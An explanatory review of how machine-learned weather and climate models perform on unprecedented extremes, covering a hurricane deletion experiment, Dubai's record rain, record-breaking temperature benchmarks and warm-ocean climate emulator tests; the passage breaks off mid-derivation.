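Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in September 2023. The versions trained on the complete data and with random removals forecast this strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts took the storm's pressure below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening from the start and then slowly recovering, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. In ERA5 the pressure fell to 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues for *SIAM News*. The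 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms were therefore at least 20 hPa too high, an error of about 40% of the storm's drop below normal pressure.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms kept up with the real storm for about a day. As the real storm passed the limit of the training data, the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, with the storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the forecast storm weakened. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

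The emulators started in 2049 also drifted back towards their training data, but they kept most of the extra warmth for ten days. Here the drift was strong enough to reverse the forecast. All 255 forecasts for Lee were wrong in the same direction, so forecasters, who usually take agreement among many forecasts as a sign of confidence, would have had no warning of the error.

One possible explanation is that FourCastNet never learned the physics of a hurricane. Above the lowest kilometre or so, the winds circling a storm are nearly in balance with its pressure:

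$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, written as gravity $g$ times the slope of a pressure surface of height $Z$ at distance $r$ from the centre. The right side is the outward effect of the wind $V$ circling the centre, plus the effect of the Earth's rotation, $f$. ERA5's storms satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's storms did not within about 200 km of the centre, and the version trained on all the data was no better than the one trained without strong storms, though it forecast the storms far better. So the imbalance probably did not cause the failure, and Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough to fix it.

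### Extrapolating and transferring

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could forecast an event with no local precedent. It could extrapolate from weaker events, or it could apply what it learned from equally strong events in other places, which they call translocation.

The version trained without strong storms could predict them only by extrapolating from Category 1 and 2 storms, and this worked for a few hectopascals at most. Its training data also contained very low pressures in mid-latitude winter storms, but these did not help because the same pressure goes with different winds and a different development in the two kinds of storm. A hurricane gets its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. A winter storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and can have very low pressure with only light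 winds.

Transfer between oceans worked better. The version trained without strong Pacific storms still forecast that all the Pacific test storms would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. It did about as well as the complete version on three of the 13 Pacific storms. The version trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better on Atlantic storms than the version trained with no strong storms at all. The two versions missing one ocean's strong storms were less accurate than the complete version, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The Atlantic test was easier because it removed few storms and kept all the Pacific ones.

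This result qualifies the mirror tests of Höver and colleagues, which suggested that learned models rely on relationships tied to particular places. FourCastNet could apply at least some of what it learned about strong storms in one region to another. Both findings can be true because flipping the planet puts every coast and mountain in an unfamiliar position at once, whereas a strong Atlantic hurricane forms in surroundings that the training data already included with weaker storms.

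### Dubai's record rain

UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* (2025) summarized the hurricane study as showing that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an October 2026 announcement from the university's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, is compatible with that summary because the models do so "by Learning from Other Regions", as its longer title adds.

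The claim is based on the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of the storm from GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi (an emulator from Fudan University) with ERA5, averaged over a box 100 km on each side. The table gives peak 12-hour rainfall for the models with published figures.

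| Source | Peak rainfall in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Highest in the Dubai box, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | About 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |

The Dubai storm was a gray swan only locally. The humidity and the northward wind each had precedents near Dubai, but their combination did not, and it carried more moisture north than any storm in the local training data. Elsewhere between 20° and 50° north, the training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

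The first version of the study had only indirect evidence that GraphCast had learned from those other storms. It mapped which parts of the input influence the rain forecast for Dubai and found influence from much of the globe. This is weak evidence because the map shows what the network uses to make a forecast, not which storms it learned from. The revised version acknowledges that transfer could also come from the network applying the same adjustable numbers at every location. In that case, a storm over Spain in the training data would change the formula used for Dubai.

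The revised version directly tested whether GraphCast could apply what it learned from storms in other regions to Dubai. The team trained GraphCast further on data for 2008 to 2017, after capping the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai region at 30 mm in 12 hours and leaving Dubai's data unchanged. The forecast peak for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores over 72 forecasts barely changed.

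This is good evidence that GraphCast's rain forecasts for Dubai depend on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The hurricane experiment left strong storms out of the training data, while this one kept them in and gave them false rainfall totals. Even a model that can extrapolate would forecast too little rain after training on data in which storms like Dubai's never bring more than 30 mm.

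Transfer also did not make GraphCast reliable for the heaviest rain. The five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, which was within the range of the training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. The smoothing described earlier explains part of this. It also explains much of FuXi's shortfall at Dubai, since FuXi forecast 44 mm one day ahead and so could produce more rain than the local record.

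Dubai is one storm, and ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast it fairly accurately. The next section covers a much larger test on broken records.

### How far the hurricane result reaches

The deletion experiment used one architecture, the original FourCastNet of 2022, which has 20 variables per grid point compared with GraphCast's 227. Sun and colleagues chose it because it was open and took comparatively little computing power to train. They expect other learned models to fail in the same way, since nearly all of them use similar training methods. That is plausible, but nobody has repeated the hurricane test on a newer model.

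Newer models do forecast hurricanes well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent emulators that produce many possible forecasts, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and Google's FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. But their training data included strong storms, so we can't tell from this result whether they could extrapolate.

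ERA5 also understates how strong hurricanes are, because the ring of strongest wind around the eye can be narrower than one of its 31 km cells. The original hurricane scale put Category 5 storms below 920 hPa, about 50 hPa lower than the experiment's cut-off. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions of FourCastNet, because all of them were scored against ERA5, but a forecast with a perfect score would still predict the real storm's winds poorly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that the newer operational emulators also forecast intensities close to ERA5's, even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses.

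The experiment also tested a larger jump than warming will produce, from Category 2 to Category 5. Real training data include Category 5 storms, and projections generally show the strongest hurricanes' winds rising by a few percent per degree of warming. A model that fails at a jump of three categories might still manage a small step beyond its strongest example. The experiment did not test small steps, though the model trained without strong storms reached about 8 hPa beyond the limit of its training data.

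### Events with no precedent anywhere

Transfer should help with one large part of climate change, the movement of familiar weather to new places. If summers in northern France become like past summers in Spain, a global model will already have trained on similar weather. The match will be imperfect because the sun is lower in France and the soil and vegetation differ. Sun and colleagues expect transfer to help with events that are new to a region, as long as similar ones have happened elsewhere.

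Models cannot learn from other regions how the hottest and most humid regions or the world's strongest storms will change with warming, because no region offers hotter conditions or stronger storms to learn from. The wettest Dubai-type storm from any region in the training data brought 126 mm of rain. If its rain grew with the moisture in the air, at 7% per kelvin, the same storm in a world 3 K warmer would bring about 154 mm. GraphCast already underestimates storms of 90 mm.

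This limit also matters for climate emulators. They are attractive partly because they can simulate thousands of years of weather with little computation, enough to estimate how often very rare storms occur, such as those expected once in 500 years. If a model cannot produce storms stronger than those in a few decades of training data, a longer simulation adds little information about more extreme ones.

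Sun and colleagues propose adding the missing events to the training data by simulating them with a physics-based model. Simulating enough ordinary weather to get a very rare event would take too long, so researchers use rare-event sampling. They run many simulations side by side, stop those that are not heading towards an extreme and copy those that are. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, use a fast learned model to predict which simulations to stop and which to copy. The conference abstract *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* reports that the frequencies of extremes found this way closely match those from very long simulations. It also reports that retraining an emulator on a few of the simulated extremes can be enough for it to forecast gray swans accurately.

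Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from real storms instead. They searched for small changes to the starting state that would make Hurricane Fiona of 2022 turn towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

An emulator trained on such events would no longer have to extrapolate, but its forecasts of them would be only as good as the model that simulated the events. Lancelin and colleagues tested their method on a simplified climate model, where a long simulation can provide the correct answer, but forecasts for the real atmosphere can't be checked until the storm occurs.

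## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Heat, cold and wind records are broken somewhere in the world nearly every day, so researchers can test models on unprecedented weather without deleting events from the training set, as Sun and colleagues did with hurricanes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, checked how well learned and physics-based models had forecast the records set over land in 2018 and 2020. The learned models did better on ordinary days but worse on records. Later studies that used other scores, other reference data or newer models partly reversed that result, most clearly for heat.

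### What counts as a record

Zhang and colleagues define a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month. The heat record for cell $s$ in month $m$ is the highest temperature in ERA5 for that cell and month from 1979 to 2017, the years on which the learned models trained:

$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \,\in\, 1979\text{–}2017,\; t \,\in\, m} x_{s,t}$$

Here $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature two metres above the ground at time $t$, sampled every six hours. A cell's July record is therefore the highest of 4,836 values. A later temperature breaks the record if $x_{s,t} > r_{s,m}$. Cold records use the minimum, and wind records use the highest wind speed ten metres above the ground. The record stays fixed even when a test year breaks it, because the models are not trained on the new record either.

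The team checked each of the grid's 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica at 00 and 12 UTC every day. In 2020 ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold ones by about five to one, whereas the two would be about equally common in a stable climate.

A monthly record need not be extreme for the year, since a record for March can be ordinary in April. The data set also favours some regions, because records are based on all four times of day but new ones are counted only at 00 and 12 UTC. A heat record can therefore usually be counted only where one of those times is close to the local afternoon. This is probably why the data set has few records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. When the team checked 06 and 18 UTC, more records appeared there and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

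### A ranking that reverses on records

The main comparison tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, the most detailed forecast that ECMWF made with its physics-based model. On all land data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, while Pangu-Weather did not. All three beat HRES for wind at nearly every lead time.

HRES had the lowest RMSE on heat, cold and wind records at almost all lead times up to ten days. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The ranking was the same in 2018, in every season, and from the tropics to the high latitudes. It also held when the team used a moving 31-day window instead of calendar months, which cut the number of heat records to 90,471.

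GraphCast's 2020 forecasts came from a version trained on data through 2019. That data may already have included values as extreme as some of the 2020 records, which could only have helped GraphCast.

### The implicit cap

The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low on record-breaking hot days and too high on record-breaking cold days. Their bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. HRES had nearly the same error for cold records whatever the margin, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

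Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data for that place. A hard cap would produce such a line, because if a model can never forecast more than the old record $r$ and the temperature reaches $r + d$, the forecast is at least $d$ too low.

Temperatures reached 49.6 °C during the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, beating Canada's all-time record by 4.6 K. A model that could not forecast temperatures above the old record would have predicted at most 45.0 °C, even one day ahead and with perfect wind and pressure forecasts.

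The real models have no hard cap and do forecast heat beyond the local record, but two days ahead they do so only about half to 60% as often as such records occur in ERA5. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid of 1.5°, with records from 1979 to 2019. ERA5 had 7,754 heat records, while GraphCast forecast 3,888, FuXi 4,616 and Pangu-Weather 4,728 at that lead time. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast only 19 cold records and 38 wind records, against 914 and 4,681 from HRES, mostly because of smoothing.

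### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues scored the models on days when a record was broken. Statisticians warn against relying on such a score because it rewards exaggeration, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would score very well, because false alarms on other days wouldn't count.

Van Velthoven and colleagues show that selecting record days also makes an ideal forecast of the average look biased. Suppose that the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 K, and that the local record is 40 °C. A model trained on squared error should forecast 38 °C. Now keep only the days on which the record falls:

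| Days kept | Average temperature on those days | Error of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | −3.1 K |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | −4.7 K |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 °C | −6.6 K |

This forecaster knows everything that can be known and has no cap, yet its error grows almost linearly with the margin. The pattern is less regular in real data, which mix days with many different forecasts, but growing bias is still weak evidence of a cap.

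But the argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible outcome instead of an average. If that outcome were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 38 °C on the record days, and its scatter would give it a larger RMSE than a constant forecast of 38 °C. So the HRES forecasts must have contained better information about the coming records, predicted extremes too often, or benefited from the choice of reference data.

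Some evidence suggests that HRES forecasts extremes too often. In the rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES forecast 5,489 heat records two days ahead, while the ECMWF analysis from which it starts its forecasts contained only 4,102. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, 2026), which Zhang co-wrote, found that learned models forecast extremes too seldom and lose points mainly through misses, while the physics-based model loses them mainly through false alarms. HRES tends to win when only observed extremes count, and learned models generally win on scores that also penalise false alarms. A heat-warning service that considers a missed heatwave far worse than a needless warning might still prefer HRES.

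To avoid the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate, though on far fewer cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the check with the standard GraphCast and found that which model was more accurate depended on the reference data. Over 1,716 cases of forecast record heat, GraphCast's RMSE against ERA5 was 1.07 K and HRES's was 1.31 K. Against the HRES analysis, GraphCast's was 1.09 K and HRES's was 0.90 K.

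### Which data set counts as the truth

No data set gives the exact temperature in every grid cell, so every score depends on a reference. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in scoring the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. This avoids penalizing models for small, permanent differences between the two data sets. But ERA5 and the HRES analysis also differ on which records were broken. On the coarse grid, only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 for 2020 also appear in the HRES analysis.

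The disagreement probably helped HRES in the main comparison. Records selected from ERA5 include cells where ERA5 happened to be too hot. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the same events were slightly milder in the HRES analysis, so HRES had less extreme values to forecast. They therefore ran a second comparison with the HRES analysis for every model and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and HRES again did best.

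Van Velthoven and colleagues tested all the models against both references. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts two days ahead for the records of 2020, with the same data set used to identify the records and measure the errors.

| Record | Reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (K) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (K) | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
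| Cold (K) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (K) | HRES analysis | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES analysis | 1.01 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

For heat and cold, HRES and the machine-learned models each score better when judged against their own data. This has little to do with records, since the ranking on all land temperatures also reverses with the choice of reference. HRES's advantage on observed wind records holds under both references, which makes it the firmest part of the original finding.

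Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, avoided both problems in a different way. For each place, they used the temperatures that had followed forecasts of a given value to turn each single forecast into a probability distribution. A model that is always 2 K too cool on hot days is not penalized, as long as its higher forecasts go with hotter days. Scored this way against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES on the 2020 records for every variable and lead time.

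The result shows that the learned forecasts contain useful information about coming records, but a forecaster could not have used all of it, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year that they scored. If it is fitted to earlier years, the conversion can only return temperatures that have already occurred, so it gives any new record a probability of zero.

### Neighbouring cells and missing rain

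The large record counts overstate the amount of independent evidence. A heatwave that breaks records once a day for three days over an area 1,000 km square at 45° latitude adds about 5,500 records, but it is one event that a model forecasts well or badly as a whole. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave spatial independence to future work. They also repeated the test with only the largest record in each cell and month, which removes repeats in time but not across neighbouring cells. Their confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the errors as independent. The agreement between 2018 and 2020, two years with different heatwaves, is better evidence than these intervals.

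The benchmark also leaves out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases. Biegert and colleagues did include record daily rain, and GraphCast beat HRES on it by a wide margin at short lead times. But they scored the forecasts against ERA5's rainfall, so GraphCast may have won partly by reproducing the flaws in its training data. Learned models remain largely untested on record rain measured by gauges and radar, apart from single cases such as Dubai.

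### Misses in common

Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models tend to miss the same events, which limits their use as checks on one another. For every grid cell and time, the team marked whether each model forecast a record, then correlated the marks between models. Every pair of learned models was positively correlated.

The correlation alone does not prove this, since accurate models would also agree with each other. Shared misses are still likely, because the models learned from the same data and minimised similar squared errors. In the rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast missed 66% of ERA5's heat records two days ahead, Pangu-Weather 63% and FuXi 62%. If these misses were independent, all three models would miss only 26% of the records. If they overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 62%, and consulting all three would hardly help.

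Therefore, when learned models all forecast that no record will be set, this is weak evidence that none will be. A physics-based model is a better cross-check, though not a fully independent one, since an older version of ECMWF's model produced ERA5.

### Single heatwaves and winter storms

Case studies examine single events in detail, and their results vary with the event. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES on three disasters in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*. They scored each model against its own reference, so the objection about reference data applies too.

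For the peak of the Pacific Northwest heatwave, from 27 to 29 June 2021, HRES had smaller errors across the region than the learned models at lead times up to 6.5 days. In the ordinary summer of 2022, the ranking was reversed. Beyond a week ahead, every model forecast the heatwave badly, with errors at least three times their ordinary level for the learned models and about twice for HRES.

These figures fit the idea that learned models lose more accuracy than physics-based ones in unprecedented conditions, but other details fit less well. In the cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did about as well as HRES. HRES had larger errors once the heat began to ease, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts made the area of extreme heat too large, which a capped model should not do.

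The winter storm of February 2021, which cut off power and water in much of Texas, gave the opposite result. Pasche and colleagues evaluated forecasts of wind chill, which combines temperature and wind to describe how cold the air feels. At College Station, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES, although every model forecast the coldest hours poorly. FourCastNet's error for those hours sometimes exceeded 40 K in forecasts made many days ahead.

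The danger of humid heat depends on moisture near the ground, which none of the three learned models forecast. For the humid heatwave of April 2023 in India and Bangladesh, Pasche and colleagues therefore substituted humidity from the 1,000 hPa pressure level, close to the surface. With that substitute, the learned models underestimated the danger over Bangladesh more than HRES did.

A list of famous disasters could also be biased against HRES, because events may do more damage when the official forecast fails, and official forecasts have mostly come from physics-based models. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make such comparisons more systematic. It covers heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air) from 2020 to 2024. It uses station measurements where possible, and includes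 marginal events so that a model cannot score well by always forecasting disaster. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite the benchmark as agreeing with Pasche and colleagues that learned models did well on the 2021 winter storm but worse than HRES on that year's heatwave.

### Learned ensembles on records

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single, smoothed forecast. An ensemble produces many sharp forecasts, and the share that break a record is the forecast probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble predicting records, because they train on the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this expectation on the records of 2022.

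Both use scores that count every day, with or without a record. The simplest is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of a record, and $o_i$ is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not. Over many days, a forecaster gets the lowest score by giving honest probabilities rather than exaggerated ones.

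*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (the operational version of FGN), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

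For example, all 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble underestimated the peak temperature in London on 19 July 2022, both 36 and 12 hours beforehand. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast's, gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the one that occurred.

Part of ECMWF's deficit comes from systematic errors that are easy to correct. When Wessel and colleagues statistically adjusted its ensemble using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of records that exceeded every member fell to between 9% and 16%. However, the adjusted ensemble forecast records too often, and its Brier score was still worse than both learned models' scores.

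The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis, on which Google's operational models had also trained. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, by 7% to 10% at three days and 16% to 19% at three and a half days. Station measurements are a fairer test, though both reference data sets also draw on them. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble.

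Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. Their main score measures how well each ensemble forecast the part of the temperature or wind range beyond the old record. With ERA5 as the reference, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days.

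They then raised the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of each month's yearly extreme. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage for heat grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Most of this gain came from days when no such record was set, so it is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks. ECMWF's ensemble forecast these extreme records about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, and the learned ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 combinations of cell and time passed the highest threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's.

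The results for cold are better evidence that learned ensembles can forecast unprecedented weather. At the highest threshold, with 203 cases, all four had smaller errors than ECMWF's ensemble on the records that were broken, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half as large. The results for wind were weaker, as they were for the older models. In two-day forecasts, the small GenCast was 29% worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the threshold set by the old record. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast started ahead of ECMWF's ensemble but fell behind for the most extreme winds at ten days, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

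Neither study included ECMWF's own learned ensemble. Both count local records, which are an easier test than weather with no precedent anywhere, because a model may have learned from similar weather elsewhere, as with Dubai's rain. WeatherNext 2 also trained on data through 2021, while Wessel and colleagues measured records against 1979 to 2017. A day in 2022 could therefore break the local heat record and still be cooler than a day in the model's training data from the same place a year or two earlier.

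## Running climate emulators over warmer oceans

The tests described so far use forecasts of a few days. A climate emulator runs for decades, so its starting state helps little, and it must simulate a warmer atmosphere from the conditions supplied to it, mainly sea temperature. The uniform warming test is climate science's standard check of whether a model can do this.

### How the test works

To measure how an atmosphere model responds to a warmer ocean, a modeller runs it twice. In the control run, the model receives the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice for each month and simulates the weather above them. In the warm run, the modeller adds 4 K to the sea surface temperatures and changes nothing else. Both runs last for decades, so averaging each one over the years removes most of the variation due to weather. The difference between the two averages is the model's response.

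Climate centres run the same experiments and compare results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which defines the details of the warmer-ocean experiment. CMIP's *AMIP with uniform 4K SST increase* adds 4 K to the sea surface temperature of ice-free water only, leaves sea ice as observed and covers 1979 to 2014. CMIP's *Experiment Setup and Forcings Guidance* extends the run to 2021 for the project's next round.

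The real ocean takes centuries to adjust fully to extra heat, but the air above a prescribed ocean adjusts within months. The test therefore isolates the atmosphere's response to warmth cheaply, without the direct effects of carbon dioxide, which stays unchanged. Scientists originally used it to compare how strongly models resist warming:

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta N}{\Delta T}$$

Here $N$ is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space, and $\Delta T$ is the surface warming. If $\lambda$ is negative, a warmer planet loses energy faster, which limits the warming. If $\lambda$ is positive, warming makes the planet gain energy, which warms it further without limit. In 1990, *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes* found that one measure of climate sensitivity varied roughly threefold among 19 physics-based models, mostly because they treated clouds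 differently. *Global and regional climate feedbacks in response to uniform warming and cooling*, by Ringer, Bodas-Salcedo and Webb, found that $\lambda$ was less negative for a 4 K warming than for a 4 K cooling in all nine models it examined.

Physics-based models agree much better on where the air warms. It warms about as much as the water over the sea and more over land, so the global average exceeds the warming imposed on the ocean. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (Singh, Brunstein and colleagues, 2026) cites average global warming of 4.48 K for the physics-based models that ran the 4 K test. If the air over the sea warms by exactly 4 K, the air over land must warm by about 5.7 K to give that average.

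Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, attribute the extra warming over land to differences in how fast air cools with height. Moist air cools slowly as it rises because its condensing vapour releases heat, and it cools even more slowly in a warmer climate. The drier air over land cools faster. Winds keep the upper air at nearly the same temperature over land and sea, so the land surface has to warm more than the sea surface to match the warmer air above.

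Global rainfall rises by about 3% per kelvin of warming, with the largest increases in the tropical convergence zones, the bands near the equator where the trade winds meet and air rises.

### Eight models on the past climate

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) applied this test to learned models. Its first phase is the common experiment by Henn and colleagues introduced earlier, which excludes the years after 2014 from training. Six groups submitted eight models. Each model ran five simulations of October 1978 to December 2024, then repeated them with the sea 2 K and 4 K warmer. The physics-based reference was CM4, from a laboratory of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

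Most of the learned models matched the average climate of the past better than CM4 did. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the most accurate ones halved CM4's error in fields such as air temperature near the ground. They also reproduced how El Niño shifts temperature and rainfall around the world, mostly with slightly smaller errors than CM4's. Their day-to-day variations were typically 2% to 10% too small, except for rain. The comparison favours the learned models because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not tuned to it.

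The learned models disagreed more about recent warming. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed too little over the held-out decade, while the others came closer to ERA5.

### Land that cooled beneath a warmer atmosphere

The eight models diverged much more when run over a warmer ocean. The table shows how each model works and how its land responded. The fourth column describes a detail of the set-up that may have affected the results.

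| Model | Developer | How it simulates | Sea temperature supplied over land | Land in the warm runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, NeuralGCM-HRD | Google | Physical equations for large-scale motion, the rest learned | None needed | Warmed more than the sea |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Six-hour steps | Interpolated from the nearest seas, and warmed too | Warmed more than the sea |
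| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | One-day steps | Long-term average, not warmed | Warmed, but with no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Six-hour steps | None needed | Cooled |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Separate snapshots | 290 K everywhere, not warmed | Cooled |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | One-month steps | Long-term average, not warmed | Cooled |

DLESyM and NeuralGCM-HRD, a version of NeuralGCM with finer output, came fairly close to CM4. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed the air over the ocean too little and cooled the land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible. There is no known mechanism by which warming all the oceans would cool the land on average. These three are also the models that warmed too little from 2015 to 2024.

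ArchesWeatherGen fell in between, with global warming smaller than that of the water and well below the 4.48 K average of the physics-based models. In Singh and colleagues' breakdown by latitude, its response to 4 K of ocean warming was close to its response to 2 K, which suggests that the response was levelling off. Its moisture response was closer to what was expected. Humidity about 3 km up near the equator rose by about 6.1% per kelvin, compared with the 7% expected from the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, although two physics-based models produced considerably larger increases.

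Rainfall was more consistent than temperature. The models varied widely, but most agreed with CM4 that it would increase in the tropical convergence zones.

### Sea temperatures for places without sea

Sea surface temperature has no value over land, but most neural networks need a number in every grid cell. In AIMIP, cBottle-1.3 used 290 K (about 17 °C) in every land cell, while ArchesWeather and MD-1.5 used an average of past sea temperatures. These values stayed the same in the warm runs, so the networks received a much warmer ocean beside unchanged land values.

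This could plausibly hold back warming over land, but it does not explain which models failed. The two ArchesWeather models had unchanged land values and still warmed the land. ACE2.1-ERA5 predicts its own land surface temperature, so it needed no fill, but it cooled the land. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as network design, must also matter.

The fill may explain one of the successes, though. DLESyM's developers filled the land cells by interpolating linearly between the sea temperatures on either side of each continent, along each line of latitude. They then added the 2 K or 4 K to the whole map, including land. The network therefore received a direct signal of warming in every land cell, whereas a physics-based model has to calculate how the air carries the warmth to land. DLESyM also receives a map of land and sea, which encourages it to ignore the filled values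 but does not force it to.

DLESyM's result still has some value, because adding 4 K to an input over land does not by itself make the land warm by more than 4 K. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, also found that the model underestimates past land warming even with the interpolated values. Rerunning it with warmer seas but unchanged inputs over land would show how much the interpolated values contribute to its land warming. Until then, NeuralGCM's land warming is better evidence that a model trained on ERA5 can pass this part of the test.

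### Persistence and the pull of the average

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) offers a more general explanation in *AI and climate modeling update*. In the training data, the best short forecast is usually that little will change, so a network learns to rely heavily on the current state of the air. When the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the network still relies on the state of the air, whereas in a physics-based model the ocean would heat the air from below.

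Some arithmetic shows when this matters over a run of 46 years. Suppose that at each step the network sets the air's departure from its training average, $x$, from the air's current departure and the sea's departure, $s$:

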